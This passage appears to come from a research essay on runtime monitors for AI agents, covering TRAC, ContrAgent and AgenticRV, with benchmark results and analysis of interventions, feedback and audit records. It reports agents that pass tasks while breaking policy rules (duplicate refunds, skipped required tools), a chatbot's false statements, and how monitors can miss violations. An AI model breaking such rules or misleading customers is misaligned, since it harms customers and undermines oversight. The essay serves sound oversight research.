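| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 12.3 |

Claude 3.7 is the worst of the four models by the second number, mostly because of one rule. All three policies forbid the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, and 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's passing runs contain such a turn. Without that rule, its scores rise from zero to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom.

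Dropping the rule would also move Claude 3.7 from last place to first in retail. The other models' scores might rise too, but no model can score higher than its outcome result, and the highest outcome result among the other three is GPT-4.1's 52.6%.

Whether the rule should count depends on the company. A customer would probably not mind reading "Let me look that up" while the agent queries a database. But the total failure rate would have been the same if Claude 3.7 had paid out money without authorisation in all those runs.

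A total can also hide progress. Suppose 98% of refund sessions break a rule about message format, 10% contain a duplicate refund, and the two are independent. The share of sessions with at least one violation is

1 − 0.02 × 0.90 = 98.2%.

If the developers eliminate duplicate refunds altogether, the total falls only to 98.0%.

Rule names also help developers choose what to repair. In 46% of its passing telecom runs, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage, which is a different problem from Claude 3.7's. On SOPBench, 74% to 100% of the violations that ContrAgent caught, depending on the model, concerned a value or a limit. A developer improving those agents would start with how they check values and limits. Because most of the violations caught were of this kind, SOPBench is weaker evidence about rules on the order of events.

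A fail signal alone would have been enough to show that many runs with successful outcomes break procedure. *Willful Disobedience* also found this pattern, using AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks recorded runs against them (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). According to Xiao and colleagues, AgentPex found a procedural violation in 83% of the Claude runs with a perfect outcome score. In one kind of violation, the agent skipped a calculator tool that its instructions required.

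However, a developer needs the rule names to interpret such a figure. The witnesses matter less for counting, although an analyst may want to read a few before deciding whether a rule should be counted. The 37 rules cover only part of each policy, so the second numbers in the table probably overstate how often the agents followed the whole policy.

### Predicting a violation

A score comes too late to help the customer in the session. TRAC's predictive version tries to act before the agent breaks a rule. At each step, it has the model generate several possible continuations of the session. It labels these continuations and progresses the rules through them. The estimated risk for a rule is

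(sampled continuations that break the rule) ÷ (all sampled continuations).

If the estimate reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor intervenes. Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead in their experiments.

In the refund session, the assistant has issued one refund by the end of step 4, so the residual formula for rule B ("at most one refund") forbids another. If the monitor samples ten continuations and four contain a refund, the estimated risk is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would intervene before the duplicate refund at step 5.

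The estimate has several weaknesses:

- If the true risk is 10%, all ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time.
- Ten continuations of three steps each require 30 extra outputs, all of which need labels, before every real step.
- The model receives no new inputs during the sampled steps. If the assistant would pay twice only after an error from the payment tool, the samples will miss this unless the model happens to imagine the error.
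- A three-step horizon is too short for some rules. Under the end-of-session version of rule C, the monitor cannot foresee a missing confirmation until the session is at most three steps from closing.

To estimate the risk, the monitor needs only a pass or fail verdict on each continuation, not a rule name or a witness. The content of the rule becomes useful, if at all, when the monitor intervenes.

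### Three ways to intervene

Alamdari and colleagues compared three interventions with leaving the agent alone. The agents received the full list of rules at every step in all cases, so the interventions differ in what they add:

| Intervention | What happens | What the model receives about the threatened rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | the model produces five outputs, and the monitor keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations | nothing |
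| Added prompt | the monitor inserts the residual formula in plain English and tells the model to double-check | what the rule still requires |
| Substitution | a copy of the model, with instructions to enforce the rules but not to do the task, writes the next output | nothing beyond the full list of rules |

For the refund at step 5, the added prompt might read: "You have already issued one refund in this session, so you may not issue another. Check that your next action complies." Resampling would instead generate five possible actions and choose one without a refund, if there was one. Checking each rule separately also lets the monitor rank an output that breaks one rule above an output that breaks three when resampling. With a single pass or fail signal, both outputs would fail and the monitor could not rank them.

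The experiments used the same three environments as the auditing tests, but the ScienceWorld agent now had to mix paints to make a target colour. Each method had 40 runs per environment. Alamdari and colleagues report that violations fell across the environments without a significant loss in task performance, and that at least one intervention helped for every combination of model and environment.

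That last result is weak evidence for any one combination. If all three interventions were useless and the four measured rates differed only by chance, the untouched agent would have the lowest rate a quarter of the time, so at least one intervention would appear to help in three combinations out of four. The pattern is more convincing because it held in every combination.

The results do not show how much the rule's content itself helps. Two of the three interventions work without passing on the threatened rule, and the third adds both the residual and an instruction to double-check. The results include no comparison with a generic warning, such as "You may be about to break a rule. Check your next action." If that warning worked equally well, the monitor would only need to predict a failure.

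### Detailed feedback and plain rejection

Planning research offers a closer test. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. A conventional program checked each plan, and GPT-4 could try again up to a limit of 15 rounds. The researchers varied how much the program disclosed about a faulty plan:

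| Feedback | Problems solved | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a single attempt | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| "Invalid" only | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5.38 |
| The first error | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.18 |
| All errors | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.42 |

The "first error" feedback resembles a rule name and a step number. It identified the first action in GPT-4's plan that could not be carried out and the conditions that were missing. If the whole plan ran, it identified any unmet goals.

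With only 50 problems, the study by Valmeekam and colleagues is too small to establish their conclusion that detail made little difference. Failures fell from 13 to 7 with the added detail, and a rough 95% interval for the improvement runs from −4 to 28 percentage points, so the detail could have been useless or very useful. The results do suggest that most of the gain comes from a plain rejection with the chance to try again, and that listing every error helps no more than giving only the first.

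Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on planning problems, graph colouring and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They reduced the feedback in stages and finally removed it, giving GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer. Most or all of the improvement remained without feedback. They attribute the gain mainly to the checker's soundness.

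TRAC's resampling is much like this last arrangement, because the model generates new outputs without learning what was wrong with the others. Repeated guessing is safe only if a wrong guess does no harm, so at the refund desk, a gate has to check each proposed refund before the assistant pays it.

Both planning studies used GPT-4. Experiments from 2026 with newer models are more favourable to detail, though not uniformly:

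- *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested planners for physical systems with several components, using GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The full method succeeded in 76.4% to 87.9% of tasks, depending on the model. A version with simplified feedback, sent to the same parts of the system, had the second-lowest success rate of the four versions.
- *TellOnce* (2026) gave coding agents rules learned from users' earlier corrections. Showing an agent only the rules relevant to its task, instead of all of them, reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. This is similar to naming the rule at risk, and the gain is modest.
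- *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) found that removing diagnostic feedback made results 11% to 31% worse on four problems. However, the comparison was with no feedback at all, so a bare "fail" might have preserved some of the benefit.

More detail can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a test close to the comparison that the TRAC experiments lack. When a language-model critic predicted a failure, the agent received a short explanation that its own model wrote for the situation, instead of a generic warning. Qwen-3-8B did no better overall than without intervention, and MiniMax-M2.1 did substantially worse. A residual formula would be more reliable, because a model's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong, but even an accurate warning can distract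 an agent that was about to do the right thing.

Another danger is that the model will repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found that all of them became more likely to make a failed tool call again when the transcript included the call and its error message. They reproduced it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call itself, and the error message made little difference. A monitor for a small agent should therefore probably not paste the witness into the prompt, because the witness contains the offending output. A sentence about what the rule still requires would be safer.

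Some corrections need more than a pass or fail signal. A plain rejection can stop a second refund, but when an agent hasn't sent a required confirmation, there is no action to reject. When a session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the obligations that are still open and prompts the agent to fulfil them. A message that says only "not finished" might be enough for an agent with three rules, but it is less likely to be enough for one with forty.

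Even a specific message may not lead to a correction. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, the agent completed 83% of permitted requests under ContrAgent, down from 90%. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent received the message about the blocked call and could have retried but didn't.

These experiments suggest building a sound check and a way to retry first. Naming the first error seems to help some models further. None of the experiments compares a temporal rule's residual with a bare "fail" while keeping everything else the same.

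### Finding the cause of a failure

A witness seems clearly useful to an engineer. The delivery task has 27 rules, so a bare "fail" on a 100-step log could refer to any of 2,700 combinations of a rule and a step. A rule name and a step number identify which one, and the engineer can start reading the log at the two recorded refunds.

There is little evidence about how much time a rule name and witness save. Alamdari and colleagues write only that witnesses may make debugging easier. Xiao and colleagues describe how an operator could use ContrAgent's reports to decide whether the agent, its environment or the policy was at fault, but they did not time anyone doing this.

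The nearest experiments use language models in place of engineers. AgentRx, which gives a judge a log of failed checks, improved the judge's accuracy in finding the decisive step. *MoMHa* (2026) has a model repeatedly revise the software around another language model, and compares three kinds of feedback on a synthetic text-classification problem:

| What the revising model received | Best accuracy |
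|---|---|
| Scores only | 41.0% |
| Scores and a summary in English | 34.9% |
| Full records of the runs | 57.0% |

The full records helped, but the summaries were worse than the scores alone. The researchers suggest that a summary hides which of several calls caused the failure. If the same holds for people, the recorded steps would help an engineer more than a fluent paraphrase. But the result comes from one synthetic problem, and a model can read thousands of lines that an engineer would skip.

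A full log is also much larger than a TRAC witness, but the witness may omit the cause of a failure, such as an error message that led the assistant to pay twice. The engineer therefore needs both, using the witness to find the right part of the log and then reading that part to find the cause.

If the live monitor reports only "fail", a company that keeps complete logs can recover the rule names and witnesses later by running each rule separately over the stored log. This takes little time and gives the same result as long as the labels are the same. If a language model supplied the labels, the company has to store them, because the model may produce different ones on a second run. The live monitor needs to name the rule only if a person or the agent has to act on that information during the session.

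### Records for auditors and regulators

The word "fail" alone gives a customer or regulator little basis for disputing a verdict. With the rule, the labels and the messages behind them, a reviewer can separately challenge the wording of the rule, the label given to a message and the logic. *SoK* uses "warrant" for evidence like this, which is separate from the verdict and which someone else can check.

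The messages may matter more than the logic, because in a dispute over a chatbot's false statements, the main evidence is what the chatbot wrote. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, a case that Alamdari and colleagues cite as a warning to companies.

According to *SoK*, the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act create demand for auditable evidence. Article 12 of the AI Act, on record-keeping, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify when a system may present a risk, and they must support monitoring once it is in use.

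This duty does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). An ordinary refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

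Article 12 requires records of events but not temporal formulas, rule names or proofs, so a company could probably comply with a good log and a monitor that reports only "fail". A TRAC witness alone would be a poor substitute for the log, because it leaves out steps that may matter to a reviewer. The witness is most useful for finding the relevant steps in the log.

Ferrando's AgenticRV keeps a fuller record. Besides the events, it stores each monitor's original verdict, the action the system took in response, and whether that action succeeded. If a monitor misses an event, AgenticRV marks that monitor as out of sync instead of continuing with an outdated state. An auditor can also replay the record through new monitors, for instance to count how often the assistant would have broken a rule the company adopted later. For older verdicts, the auditor needs to know which version of each rule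 and labelling function was in use at the time.

### What the rules and records cost

Most of the effort goes into setting up a symbolic monitor, even one that reports only "fail", because someone has to write the rules and connect them to the agent. For one temporal formula in the incident-response example, Ferrando needed 57 lines of code to turn events into labels, 15 to classify reports and 76 to connect the external monitor. The example also required a list of 17 data fields that the monitor may use and four that it may not. The line counts include comments and blank lines and are not estimates of working time.

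Larger policies need more rules. ContrAgent evaluated between 38 and 65 contracts on each SOPBench call. Xiao and colleagues do not report how long people spent inspecting them. Computation takes little time by comparison, with a median of 0.6 milliseconds per call to check 43 contracts on τ²-bench.

Naming the rule takes almost no extra computation, as long as the monitor keeps the rules separate. Writing the audit file also added little time in Ferrando's measurements, less than 0.09 milliseconds per operation. Even the safer setting, which writes out each record immediately, did not force the computer to save it to disk, so a power failure could still erase the last entries, which may be the ones an investigator most wants.

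The larger drawback of a witness is that it can expose private data. TRAC stores the full input and output of each recorded step, which at a refund desk may include addresses, card details or the medical reason for a cancelled trip. A "fail" signal alone reveals none of this. AgenticRV's temporal monitor uses true-or-false labels and the name of the action, without the text of the report. This keeps the text private, but a reviewer has to trust the labels without being able to check them against it.

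A compromise is to keep the messages in a restricted store and put only the labels and a hash of each message in the witness. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text changes. A reviewer with access to the store can then confirm that nobody has altered the message. In Ferrando's tests, hashing a large event of 256 kilobytes took about three-quarters of a millisecond. Anyone could guess a short message such as "yes" and compare the codes, so the company should add a secret value before hashing. Once the company deletes a message, nobody can check its label again.

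False confidence is harder to measure. Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. A witness may increase overconfidence more than a bare "pass" would, because a formula and a list of steps look rigorous even though they cover only the rules someone thought to write.

Alamdari and colleagues also note that a company could monitor compliance with a malicious specification. For example, it might forbid its assistant to mention the customer's right to a refund, and use the witnesses to find and change every answer that honestly mentions it.

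### Evidence from deployed systems

The papers on TRAC, ContrAgent and AgenticRV report no results from a deployed product. Besides the scripted tests, Ferrando made four runs in which a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the incident-response agent's actions. The monitor let the safe run finish and blocked the unsafe action in each of the other three. Ferrando ran each scenario only once and presents the runs as illustrations of how the system works.

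A company with a live monitor could test directly whether the witness helps engineers diagnose failures. For each alarm, it could randomly give the engineer a bare "fail", the rule name and step, or the full witness. The engineer would have access to the log in all three cases. The company would record how long the diagnosis took and whether a second engineer agreed with it. If a diagnosis takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, about 140 alarms per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-minute difference between any two groups.
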